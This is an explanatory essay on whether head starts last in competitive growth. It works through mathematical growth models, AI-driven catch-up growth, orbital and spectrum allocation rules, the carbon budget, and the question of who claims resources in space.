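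These models are idealised, but Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern persists when they allow for reinforcements and more realistic losses. A far more detailed invasion model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, gives the same result. The historical support consists of examples, such as Germany's invasion of France in 1940. Germany exploited a gap in the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, which did not cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, France might have closed the gap.

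The pattern also holds only if the number of places to attack stays limited. If the front lengthens, or programmers add new flaws, as fast as the two sides grow, the defender never fills the gaps. In the invasion example, 80 per cent of the attacking force would then get through at every scale. Some defences also cannot fill their gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe find filling the gaps more plausible with defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn.

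States in general are sometimes better off when attack becomes easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is then expensive and the wars that still happen are large. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, shorter and cheaper. But a late starter facing a leader twice its size may still lose such a war.

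## What happens to a head start when growth speeds up?

If an actor's percentage growth rate rises as it gets larger, a head start makes it ever larger relative to its rivals, and a smaller rival can lose even if it grows more efficiently. A new technology can also speed up growth just once, first for the leader and some years later for the late starter. The ratio of the leader's size to the late starter's then rises during the delay and stays at the higher level afterward.

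### The growth order

Exponential growth is one of several growth laws that chemists and biologists worked out while studying molecules that copy themselves. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski made the first artificial molecule of this kind, a piece of DNA six bases long. Two three-base pieces line up along an existing molecule and join to form a copy.

The growth was slower than exponential because a copy tends to stick to its template, and a stuck pair can't copy anything. The more molecules there are, the larger the share that is stuck. The number of free templates rises only with the square root of the total, so doubling the total raises production by 41 per cent, whereas under exponential growth it would double production.

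In the general form that von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry later applied to compound interest, something of size N grows according to:

dN/dt = kN^p

Here k measures efficiency (the growth rate at size 1) and p is the growth order, which is ½ for the DNA molecules and 1 for ordinary compound interest. Dividing both sides by N gives the percentage growth rate, kN^(p − 1). As size increases, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

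If p is not 1, the size after t years is:

N(t) = [N₀^(1 − p) + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

The table compares a leader of size 2 with a late starter of size 1. Both have a k of 0.05.

| Year | Ratio gap, p = ½ | Ratio gap, p = 1 | Ratio gap, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.81 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.79 | 2 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 1.77 | 2 | 101 |

The time lag stays at 16.6 years when p is ½, 13.9 years when p is 1, and 10 years when p is 2.

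### Growth that slows with size

Below 1, a head start fades. The starting size enters the solution only through the term N₀^(1 − p), which stays fixed while the other term grows with time. Eventually the first term is negligible, and the ratio between two actors with efficiencies k₁ and k₂ tends to:

(k₁/k₂)^(1/(1 − p))

The long-run ratio does not depend on the starting sizes. If the two are equally efficient, it tends to 1, although this can take a long time. When p is ½, the ratio in the table falls to 1.25 after 100 years and 1.03 after 1,000. The absolute gap still widens, from 1 to about 3 in the first century.

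A more efficient actor ends up larger by a fixed factor. In Szathmáry's example, two competitors have efficiencies of 1.2 and 1. The final ratio of their sizes is 1.44 if p is ½, about 2.5 if it is 0.8, about 6.2 if it is 0.9, and about 83 million if it is 0.99. Szathmáry notes that in a finite population a ratio that large would mean extinction for the weaker type, because there can't be less than one individual.

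At lower growth orders, the weaker competitor survives because its percentage growth rate rises as it becomes rarer. Varga and Szathmáry (1997), in *An extremum principle for parabolic competition*, proved that when p is ½, all competing types persist even if their total number is fixed, and they settle at the same proportions whatever their starting numbers.

von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry proposed using this property to reduce inequality. They wanted central banks to set a growth order for money slightly below 1, so that large fortunes would earn a lower percentage than small ones. At 5 per cent interest and a p of 0.95, one euro would grow 87-fold in a century and a billion euros only 5.5-fold. But the owner of the billion would still be 63 million times as rich as the owner of the single euro. When p is close to 1, a large head start lasts for a very long time.

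The result also depends on what causes the slowdown. In Meszéna and Szathmáry's analysis, the rarer type has an advantage only if its own numbers limit its growth. If the combined numbers of both types limit both equally, being rare gives no advantage, and the more efficient type displaces the other. The same distinction applies to companies. A large firm may grow slowly because it is hard to manage, which gives smaller rivals a chance to catch up, but if the cause is an industry-wide shortage of engineers, the shortage slows its rivals too.

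When competitors have different growth orders, the winner can depend on whether growth is limited. Schuster, in *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today*, argues that only a faster exponential grower, or one whose growth order is above 1, can compete successfully with an exponential grower. That is true if growth is unlimited, because an exponential curve eventually overtakes any curve with a lower growth order. But Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, found that a subexponential competitor can drive out an exponential one, and that the reverse is impossible in principle. Limits can explain this. When the total is fixed, the subexponential competitor's percentage growth rate is very high whenever it is rare, so it never disappears. If that rate is still higher than its rival's when it fills the available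 space, the rival dies out.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Above 1, a head start grows. The simplest case is hyperbolic growth with p at 2, where the percentage growth rate is proportional to size. The solution becomes:

N(t) = N₀ / (1 − kN₀t)

When kN₀t reaches 1, the formula gives an infinite size, which exponential growth never reaches. With k at 0.05, the leader, which starts at size 2, reaches that point in year 10. Its first doubling takes five years, its second two and a half, and its third one and a quarter. The late starter, which starts at size 1, needs ten years for its first doubling. In year 9 the leader has reached 20 and the late starter about 1.8, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 11.

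Under hyperbolic growth, a late starter can fall further behind even if it is more efficient than the leader. Suppose its k is 50 per cent higher, at 0.075. Under exponential growth, it would grow at 7.5 per cent against the leader's 5 per cent and draw level in about 28 years. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is k times size, so the late starter begins at 0.075 × 1, or 7.5 per cent, and the leader at 0.05 × 2, or 10 per cent. By year 9 the leader is 6.5 times as large, and it reaches infinity in year 10, more than three years before the late starter would.

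Whoever has the higher percentage growth rate at the start wins, because growing faster increases their size relative to the other's, which further increases their advantage in growth rate. If the leader is R times as large, the challenger's k must be more than R^(p − 1) times the leader's for the challenger to win. The table gives this threshold as a multiple of the leader's k.

| Leader's relative size | p = 1.05 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
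|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.11 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 10 | 100 |

Superexponential growth doesn't always protect the leader. With a growth order of 1.05, a challenger half the leader's size needs only a 4 per cent advantage in efficiency to overtake it, so one with a 50 per cent advantage would win. If one economy grew at 2 per cent, another eight times as large would grow at about 2.2 per cent. Differences in policy or luck could easily outweigh that difference.

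The same growth order affects private fortunes far more, because they differ so much in size. At a nominal interest rate of 5 per cent and a p of 1.05, one euro becomes about 4.80 euros in thirty years, while a billion euros becomes about 115 billion.

In *Emergence of the Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1979) used hyperbolic growth to explain why there are millions of species but only one basic genetic code. They described a hypercycle, a closed loop of self-copying molecules in which each one helps the next to form. Because each molecule forms at a rate that depends on both its own concentration and its helper's, the loop grows in proportion to the square of its concentration. The first loop to become dominant would then have been almost impossible to displace, because a newcomer a hundredth of its size would have to be more than a hundred times as efficient to outgrow it.

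Eigen and Schuster called this once-for-ever selection. According to *Hypercycle* (2016), an overview of the theory by Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, the winner usually survives even large fluctuations in the numbers of its component molecules. But nobody has yet demonstrated a hypercycle experimentally. A 2012 experiment produced a related network of cooperating RNA fragments, but the network didn't have the required structure. The genetic code might be universal for some other reason, so its universality is weak evidence that hyperbolic competition ever took place.

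Some companies may have an advantage of this kind. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry cite the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that firms based on natural resources face diminishing returns while firms based on knowledge enjoy increasing returns. A product may become more useful as more people adopt it, or its maker may spread the development cost over more sales. The most common product can then beat a better one. But increasing returns don't necessarily mean that a knowledge-based firm's growth rate keeps rising with its size, and a firm that already has most of its market can't keep accelerating there.

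No real actor becomes infinitely large, so the acceleration has to stop somewhere, and the outcome depends heavily on when it stops and what follows. Suppose each actor in the example accelerates until it reaches size 20 and then grows exponentially at the rate it has reached, which is 100 per cent a year with continuous compounding. The leader reaches size 20 in year 9 and the late starter in year 19. At that point the leader is about 22,000 times as large, and it stays that much larger if nothing else changes. This ratio is the earlier formula e^(gD) with g = 1 and D = 10. The shape of the acceleration affected the lasting ratio only by determining the lag and the final rate.

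### A single acceleration that arrives late

A growth rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to an actor's size. Suppose a new technology gradually raises the leader's growth rate from G to G + b. The late starter gets the same boost, following the same path, but D years later.

At any moment, the leader's boost is b(t) and the late starter's is b(t − D). The logarithm of the ratio gap rises at the difference between them, so its total rise is the area between the two curves on a graph of growth rates against time. The second curve is the first one moved D years to the right. At every height the curves are D years apart, and the height of the full boost is b, so the area is bD. The gap between the two actors is therefore multiplied by:

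e^(bD)

For a given delay and final boost, the extra gap ends up the same size whether the boost arrives overnight, in a straight line or along an S-curve. If the acceleration takes longer, the gap just opens more slowly. The earlier example of an economy that suddenly switches to annual doubling is a special case of the same formula.

The table gives the factor by which the ratio gap widens. The last row roughly corresponds to growth rising from 2 per cent a year to annual doubling.

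| Full boost to growth | 2-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 5 points | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 16 points | 1.38 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 67 points | 3.8 | 810 | 660,000 |

A small boost to growth that arrives after a long delay can widen the income gap between countries as much as a large boost that arrives after a short one. Income per person in Mali was roughly a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is roughly a twenty-fifth today, so the gap has widened fivefold. (The 1800 figure is very uncertain because it relies on estimates for West Africa as a whole.) A boost to annual growth of 1.6 percentage points that arrived a century late would widen the gap fivefold, and so would a boost of 16 points that arrived ten years late.

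The gap lasts only if the boost is permanent. If growth speeds up for a while and then returns to its old rate, the late starter goes through the same spurt D years later and recovers all the ground it lost. A technology that doubles everyone's output once therefore leaves no lasting gap in relative output, however long the late starter takes to adopt it, unless the leader took resources in fixed supply in the meantime.

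### Catch-up growth after transformative AI

A 2026 model applies this reasoning to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its author, a grantmaker who works on growth in poorer countries, treats an economy as a collection of tasks that people or machines can do. As machines get cheaper and more capable, the automated share of tasks rises along an S-curve, and the growth rate rises with it.

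In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to go from today's level of automation to full automation. This is a compromise between about 5 years, if the whole economy changed as fast as AI software is improving, and about 30 years, if automation spread as slowly as some earlier technologies. The fully automated economy then grows by 18 per cent a year, a figure from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later.

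After 25 years, when the poorer countries have also finished automating, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The formula gives almost the same answer. If growth would otherwise have been about 2 per cent, the boost is 16 percentage points, and a ten-year delay reduces income by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5. People in these countries are still much richer than they are today, but they lose most of the additional gain that earlier automation would have brought.

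The author has several reasons for expecting a lag, even though people in poor countries can already use leading AI models on their phones:

- Rich economies do more cognitive work, such as banking, law and software, which AI will probably automate first. Mali depends more on farming and mining.
- Robots and other machines are expensive. Poor countries have less money to buy them and pay higher interest rates, which may rise further if investors move their capital to fast-growing rich countries.
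- Low wages make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves $15,000 if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but loses $48,000 if it replaces one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi.
- Automation also needs reliable electricity, internet connections, skilled managers and often existing factories, which rich countries are more likely to have.

All of these except the first enter the model through the relative cost of machines and workers. The lag is the time machines take to halve in cost, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to overcome a country's disadvantage. If machine costs halve every three years and a country's cost ratio is ten times worse than the leader's, it needs about 3.3 halvings and lags by ten years. The wage difference alone would mean a lag of about 15 years for the worker in Lilongwe. On this reasoning, the lag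 would shrink if machines became cheaper more quickly, so a faster take-off need not leave poor countries further behind. The choice of ten years also draws on the measured spread of earlier technologies.

The assumption that every country eventually completes the curve may be too optimistic. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many followers never did in the past. Electricity and effective use of computers still haven't fully spread across much of the world. The few countries that reached the frontier generally used low wages to enter export industries and reinvested what they earned. AI might close that route by automating the low-wage work.

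The author accepts that poor infrastructure, conflict or weak institutions might leave poorer countries with less automation or slower growth. The gap would then never stop widening. If a country's full growth boost were 12 points instead of 16, its ratio gap with the leader would still widen by about half every decade after both had finished automating.

A more basic doubt is whether machines will be able to do most physical work. The author concedes that if they can't, the take-off would end early and countries with many young workers could specialise in physical production. The model covers only the take-off, and the gap might also close afterwards if growth then depended mainly on ideas that poorer countries could copy for free.

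### Has growth been speeding up?

Over the very long run, world output has grown faster than exponentially. In the estimates used by Roodman (2020) in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, it rose from about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019, in constant prices. Roodman fitted these estimates with a statistical model that allows the growth rate to rise with output and includes random shocks. In most periods, actual output stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. When he ran the model forward from 2019, output became infinite in nearly every simulation, with a median date of 2047.

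Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that must eventually matter, such as natural resources or the time it takes to adopt inventions. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

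The model also fits some recent periods badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than predicted. A single large acceleration during the Industrial Revolution, followed by roughly exponential growth, seems to describe the past two centuries better than continuous acceleration. The long-run pattern depends on the oldest figures, which are partly guesswork.

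Economic theory allows either outcome, depending on where new technology comes from. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of the economy's size, which keeps long-run growth steady. In Roodman's example, the economy can also invest in technology, so growth speeds up. Suppose it starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double in the first generation, output quadruples, because there are twice as many resources and each produces twice as much. With four times the output to invest, the economy adds four units of each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

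The example assumes that research keeps producing technology at the same cost. Roodman notes that ideas may be getting harder to find, and that improving computer chips takes more and more money. Growth can still accelerate if research budgets rise fast enough to compensate. Population growth has slowed in most rich countries over the past century, which removes one source of acceleration. AI might restore it, because an economy that can build more machine workers doesn't have to wait for its human population to grow.

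Even if the world as a whole grows superexponentially, a larger country doesn't necessarily grow faster than a smaller one. Roodman's figures are for total world output, and ideas spread between countries. If each country's growth rate depends on the world's total stock of knowledge, growth speeds up for all of them. Two equally efficient countries then keep the same relative size, and a more efficient late starter still overtakes the leader. A leader gains from acceleration only to the extent that its growth depends on its own size, for example because it keeps discoveries secret or has to build the machines at home. Trade weakens that connection further.

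The case for faster future growth rests mainly on theory. In a review of growth models, Philip Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, because machines could then make more machines. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would generally have to improve technology as well. In a separate model, Davidson, Korinek and two colleagues find that fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of other sectors could lead to runaway growth within six years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the main objections to explosive growth and judged it plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but they didn't think anyone could yet be highly confident of it.

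Most economists expect much less. They mostly estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to consider a scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts still expected growth of only about 5 per cent a year in 2050, and economists expected less. These forecasts allow for regulation and for tasks that remain hard to automate, whereas the 18 per cent figure assumes full automation. The catch-up model's author replies that people who expected AI to become powerful have had a better record over the past five years than the sceptics. That is a reason to take full automation seriously, but predicting AI capabilities is different from predicting how fast an economy will grow once it uses AI.

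If the economists are right, a late starter would lose little from a delayed boost. If AI adds 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, a ten-year delay would leave the late starter's income 1 to 14 per cent lower than if it had adopted AI at the same time as the leader.

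## Do limits on growth help late starters or shut them out?

A limit helps a late starter if it stops the leader's growth but not the late starter's. If both draw on the same limited resource, the leader can take most of it first, and a late starter that grows no faster then keeps a small share permanently. A late starter that grows faster may still win, but only if holders of the resource sometimes have to give it up.

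### Own ceilings and shared ceilings

The simplest description of growth that slows near a limit is the logistic equation:

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K)

Here K is the ceiling. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half the ceiling the percentage growth rate is half of g, and at the ceiling it is zero.

If each actor has its own ceiling, the N in the bracket is that actor's size. If they share a ceiling, the bracket contains their combined size instead, so it slows everyone's growth by the same proportion. In the table, both actors start at size 1 and at first double every year, but the late starter begins ten years after the leader. The ceiling is one million, either for each actor or for the two together. The leader's size is almost the same in both cases, so the table gives it once.

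| Year | Leader | Late starter, own ceiling | Late starter, shared ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 512,000 | 1,023 | 500 |
| 25 | 971,000 | 31,700 | 948 |
| 30 | 999,000 | 512,000 | 976 |
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 999,000 | 977 |

If each has its own ceiling, the ratio between the leader and the late starter falls from about 1,000 in year 10 to 2 in year 30, then nearly disappears. The late starter can catch up without growing faster than the leader did, because the leader's growth slows as it nears its ceiling. If they share a ceiling, the ratio stays at about 1,000, and the late starter ends up with roughly 0.1 per cent of the total. Had it begun in year 20, with half the stock already gone, it would never have doubled.

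Each actor may also have a different ceiling. The final ratio between the actors is then the ratio between their ceilings, no matter who started first. The limits of technology could act as a separate ceiling for each actor, at the same level for everyone. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson assumes that a leading country would eventually reach these limits and stop growing, and that other countries would then catch up.

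Many limits are partly shared. Ecologists describe them with a model named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, in which each actor's growth depends on its own size plus a multiple, a, of the other's:

dN₁/dt = gN₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K)

If a is 0, the ceilings are separate, and if it is 1, they are fully shared. For any value below 1, two otherwise equal actors end up the same size, no matter how late one of them started. The self-copying molecules that Meszéna and Szathmáry studied behave similarly. If a is above 1, each actor hinders the other more than itself, and the one with the head start drives the other out.

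In the partly shared case, though, a leader that has already reached one million has to shrink by a third for the two actors to become equal, because with a at 0.5 and K at one million, both end up at about 667,000. If the leader never shrinks, the late starter stops at 500,000.

### Turnover and tenure

If exponential growth has no limits, a late starter that grows faster than the leader always overtakes it eventually. A shared ceiling can prevent this. Suppose the late starter in the table grows at a rate 50 per cent higher than the leader's. Without a ceiling, it would catch up 20 years after it began, when each had reached about a billion. With a shared ceiling of one million, the stock runs out about 10 years after the late starter began, and the late starter has 2.9 per cent of it. If nobody ever gives up a holding, the late starter's higher growth rate cannot increase its share after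 that.

The biologist Manfred Eigen's 1971 model of early evolution has the same fixed total and the opposite result. Leaving out mutation, the amount x of each type of molecule changes according to:

dx/dt = x(g − ḡ)

Here g is the type's own growth rate and ḡ is the average growth rate, weighted by size. *The quasispecies distribution* (2016) explains that the negative term represents molecules that disappear and keeps the total constant. The equation has the same form as the earlier one for shares, so the fastest grower ends up with everything. *A stochastic version of the Eigen model* (2009) points out that the equations apply to any self-replicating entities whose total number is constant.

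In this model, a slow-growing leader's holdings shrink, not just its share of a growing total. A great power might tolerate relative decline but fight to prevent absolute decline, so the kind of limit may affect the risk of war as well as the final distribution.

Eigen's model contains a great deal of turnover. If growth rates average 5 per cent, then 5 per cent of all holdings disappear each year and the survivors replace them. Real turnover can be much slower. Let a fraction d of everyone's holdings become free each year, and let the actors take up the freed amount in proportion to their size multiplied by their growth rate. The ratio between the late starter (rate g₁) and the leader (rate g₂) then rises at:

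d × (g₁ − g₂) / ḡ

Suppose the leader holds 90 units and the late starter 10, the late starter's growth rate is again 50 per cent higher, and a fifth of each one's holdings becomes free each year. They divide the 20 free units in the ratio 90 to 15, so in the first year the late starter loses 2 units and receives 2.86, while the leader loses 18 and receives 17.14. The next table shows how long the late starter takes to catch up.

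| Average tenure | Share freed each year | Years until the late starter draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 25 |
| 20 years | 5% | 100 |
| 100 years | 1% | 500 |
| Unlimited | 0% | Never |

With these numbers, overtaking takes about five times the average tenure. Laboratory populations provide a parallel in the chemostat, a vessel into which fresh nutrients flow while the contents flow out. In a model with four competing molecules, *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) found that a faster outflow drives the molecules to extinction one by one, starting with the slowest to copy itself.

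Property rules therefore matter once a shared resource is fully claimed. Permanent ownership protects whoever came first, while leases, expiring licences and patents (which usually last twenty years) create turnover. Markets create only partial turnover. A faster late starter can buy or rent land from the leader and put it to better use, but the leader receives the price or the rent, so its wealth declines much more slowly than its use of the land.

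Turnover isn't always good for late starters, either. It favours whoever is better at claiming what becomes free, which may be the leader. Short tenure also discourages people from investing in what they hold.

### Satellite orbits and radio spectrum

A satellite about 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed antenna can point at it. Only one orbit, the geostationary orbit, allows this, and satellites close together on it can interfere with each other's signals. Rao and Szumilo (2026), in *Competitive satellite placement and the economic geography of the geostationary orbit*, report that satellite television, which comes almost entirely from this orbit, was a $77 billion business in 2023.

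Governments file for positions on the ring and for frequencies on behalf of their operators with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Nobody owns a position or can buy one on an international market. The basic principle is first come, first served. A government submits a description of a planned system up to seven years before it is due to start, then negotiates with the governments whose existing or earlier-filed systems it might disturb. Once the ITU has recorded the frequencies, later applicants have to avoid interfering with them.

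As early as December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other countries near the equator objected to this in the Bogotá Declaration (JAXA, *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, 1976). They claimed sovereignty over the parts of the orbit above their territory and demanded that anyone placing a satellite there ask permission. They also denied that existing satellites had any right to their positions. Under the declaration, the parts above the open sea would belong to all humanity.

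The declaration's signatories made an argument explicitly about late starters. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate outer space, but the signatories replied that in practice the rule favoured countries already using the orbit. They called the result a "technological partition of the orbit", which they considered a form of national appropriation.

The claim failed. Oberst (2002) recalls in *Equitable Access To Space* that conferences in the 1980s had to debate it but did not take it seriously. Colombia still referred to it in 2015, when seventeen states, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, put on record with the ITU that they could not recognise it.

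The complaint behind it did influence the rules. The ITU's constitution describes orbits and frequencies as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable access, considering the special needs of developing countries. As the geostationary orbit became crowded, the ITU's members also adopted plans that reserve spectrum for countries that can't yet use it. Each country has a fixed orbital position and a set amount of spectrum, which it may take up at any time without paying. According to the ITU, the plans cover a considerable part of the frequencies available for satellite communication. An ITU resolution also states that registering a frequency gives no country permanent priority.

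The reserves have lost some of their value while their owners waited. After the members revised the plans for satellite broadcasting outside the Americas in 2000, more and more additional systems entered the same frequencies through "implicit agreement", which treats a government that doesn't reply as having consented. In 2023 the ITU reported that most of the reserved assignments in those regions had become less well protected against interference. A conference in 2019 had already created a procedure for replacing the worst affected assignments, and Pham Viet (2022), in *Implementation of Resolution 559 (WRC-19)*, counted 45 governments that used it. Governments evidently have to defend their reserved shares, and those that most need a reserved share often have the fewest staff to answer technical letters.

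The ring is also less full than the signatories at Bogotá feared. Rao and Szumilo's data show that in 2021, 321 commercial satellites occupied 189 of its 360 degrees of longitude, and 183 government satellites occupied 130. Positions over the Americas and Asia are crowded, while long stretches over the oceans are empty. Rao and Szumilo also find that commercial satellites are spread roughly in proportion to the income they can reach, which fits a model in which new operators keep entering until the profit only just covers the cost. The model assumes free entry, so the fit doesn't prove that newcomers have a fair chance, but early users don't seem to have shut them out.

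### The race for low orbits

Competition has since moved to low Earth orbit, a few hundred to about two thousand kilometres up, where satellites pass overhead quickly, so an operator needs many of them to provide continuous service. *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that governments regulate these orbits mainly through national licences and have no international framework for allocating them. Early entrants can therefore occupy the most valuable altitudes.

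SpaceX has a very large lead over its rivals. It began building its Starlink constellation in earnest in late 2019, and by the end of November 2026 it had nearly 11,200 working satellites, about 65 per cent of all operational spacecraft, according to *A vision of the future* (2026). Its closest rivals in July were OneWeb with 654 satellites, Amazon with 394 and China's Qianfan with 238, according to AzerNEWS's *Starlink satellite fleet reaches 11,000 in orbit, Elon Musk says* (2026).

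CircleID's *Starlink Passes 10,000 Satellites, Expanding Global Internet Reach* reports that a Starlink satellite typically works for about five years. To keep its constellation at the present size, SpaceX has to launch around 2,200 satellites a year, more than three times OneWeb's entire fleet. In the tenure table, five-year turnover lets a faster late starter catch up within a generation. But SpaceX is both the leader and the fastest launcher, so turnover doesn't currently help its rivals. Priority under the ITU's rules also belongs to the whole system, so an operator keeps its priority when it replaces an old satellite.

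A late starter can respond by claiming resources it hopes to use later. *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations* (2026) observes that first-come priority has encouraged operators to file for systems that exist only on paper. UBC Magazine's *Over one million satellites have been proposed* describes filings for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. Cheng and Ma (2026) report in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion* that China then filed for over 200,000 more, including two constellations of 96,714 satellites each.

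The ITU limits speculative claims by setting deadlines for launching satellites. According to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, an operator must have 10 per cent of its constellation in orbit within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen. Each of the two largest Chinese constellations would need about 9,700 satellites in orbit by the ninth year. Until then, anyone who wants the same frequencies and orbits has to coordinate with a system that may never be launched. The deadlines take unused claims away from speculators, but they can't make room for late starters where a leader uses what it has claimed.

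American rules are more favorable to late starters. Within the United States, satellite constellations with equal status split the spectrum equally when they would otherwise interfere with each other. Over foreign territory and the open sea, first-come priority applies instead, according to *Spectrum Sharing Among Broadband LEO Mega-Constellations*.

### The carbon budget

The atmosphere sets a different kind of shared limit. For any limit on global warming, people can emit only a roughly fixed total of carbon dioxide, known as the carbon budget. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in its 2021 assessment that people had emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, and that from 2020 on they could emit about 500 billion more and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. People had therefore used about 83 per cent of the 1.5°C budget before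 2020, and at some 40 billion tonnes a year, they have used more than half of the remainder since.

Early industrialisers used much of the carbon budget. According to the IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions, North America and Europe emitted 39 per cent of the carbon dioxide released between 1850 and 2019, and Africa and southern Asia emitted 11 per cent. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so the used part of the budget becomes available again only if someone removes the gas.

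Climate rules that favour late starters have been weak. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 recognised that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified, set binding targets only for richer countries. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target, and no country has a reserved share of the carbon budget.

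Yet the carbon budget hasn't stopped late starters from growing, because nobody enforces it. China has emitted more each year than the United States since about 2006. When a limit isn't enforced, countries exceed it and everyone bears the damage. Cheaper solar power also makes the limit less important for growth, since a country that industrialises now needs less of the budget than Britain or America did. A shared limit is most dangerous to a late starter when the leader can physically keep others from using the limited resource and there is no substitute for it.

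### New resources in space

Davidson thinks sunlight in space could become such a resource. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. People now use roughly 20 terawatts, and it would take about 44 doublings to reach the sun's whole output. That would take about 1,300 years at one doubling every thirty years, but 44 years if the economy doubled every year, as some forecasts for the period after AGI suggest.

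His Forethought essay describes a country that has got far ahead in technology and produces 90 per cent of world output. If everyone stayed on Earth, the limits of technology would make that lead temporary. But if the country used its lead to take 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, the others would still have only a tenth of the energy and materials after matching its technology, and its lead in resources would be permanent.

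The argument doesn't require the leader to take more than its share of output, but it assumes that holdings in space are permanent. Solar collectors wear out like satellites, so the leader's holdings are permanent only if it can keep replacing its collectors and exclude others from the orbits they use. If it lost that ability or split into rival states, the shares could change again.

Countries that were "shut out" could still be richer than anyone today can easily imagine. The sun puts out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a group of countries with a tenth of that output would have about 220 million times the sunlight that falls on this planet. Their safety would depend on whether defence needs a fixed amount of resources or a fixed proportion of the leader's resources.

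### Could the first mover take more than its share?

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Other countries might foresee this and resist, because the leader would afterwards be strong enough to dominate them. But the leader might be able to promise credibly to respect their sovereignty.

The shared-ceiling model can be used to estimate how large a head start would be enough. Suppose each country's first settlement in space is proportional to its output on Earth, and all settlements then grow at the same rate until the resources run out. If all countries start together, each ends up with a share of the resources equal to its share of output on Earth. If one starts early, the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's doubles for each doubling time in its head start.

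| Leader's share of world output | Head start needed for 90% of the resources | Head start needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 3.5 doublings |
| 60% | 2.6 doublings | 6.0 doublings |
| 25% | 4.8 doublings | 8.2 doublings |
| 10% | 6.3 doublings | 9.8 doublings |

A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share today, would need fewer than five doublings. If settlements doubled every year, it would need a head start of under five years. So a winner-takes-all result only requires growth that is fast compared with the delay before others follow, not a special advantage in space. Other countries could shorten the delay by copying the technology, or prevent the head start by threatening force while they still can.

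Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) suggests how small the first settlement might be. They imagined machines that take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, with each batch of collectors powering the production of the next. On their assumptions, this takes about three decades. About six hours of the sun's output would then be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy they could ever reach. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, not to study rivalry between countries, and their machines go far beyond anything that exists. But if their estimates are even roughly right, the size of a country's economy on Earth would matter less than how soon the country started building.

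In interstellar travel, speed can matter more than a head start. If a leader sends out probes at half the speed of light and a late starter follows ten years later at 55 per cent, the late starter's probes overtake after travelling for a hundred years, 55 light years from home. The galaxy is around 100,000 light years across, so the late starter would be first to reach almost all of its stars except the nearest ones. But if both have the same top speed, the late starter never reaches a new star first.

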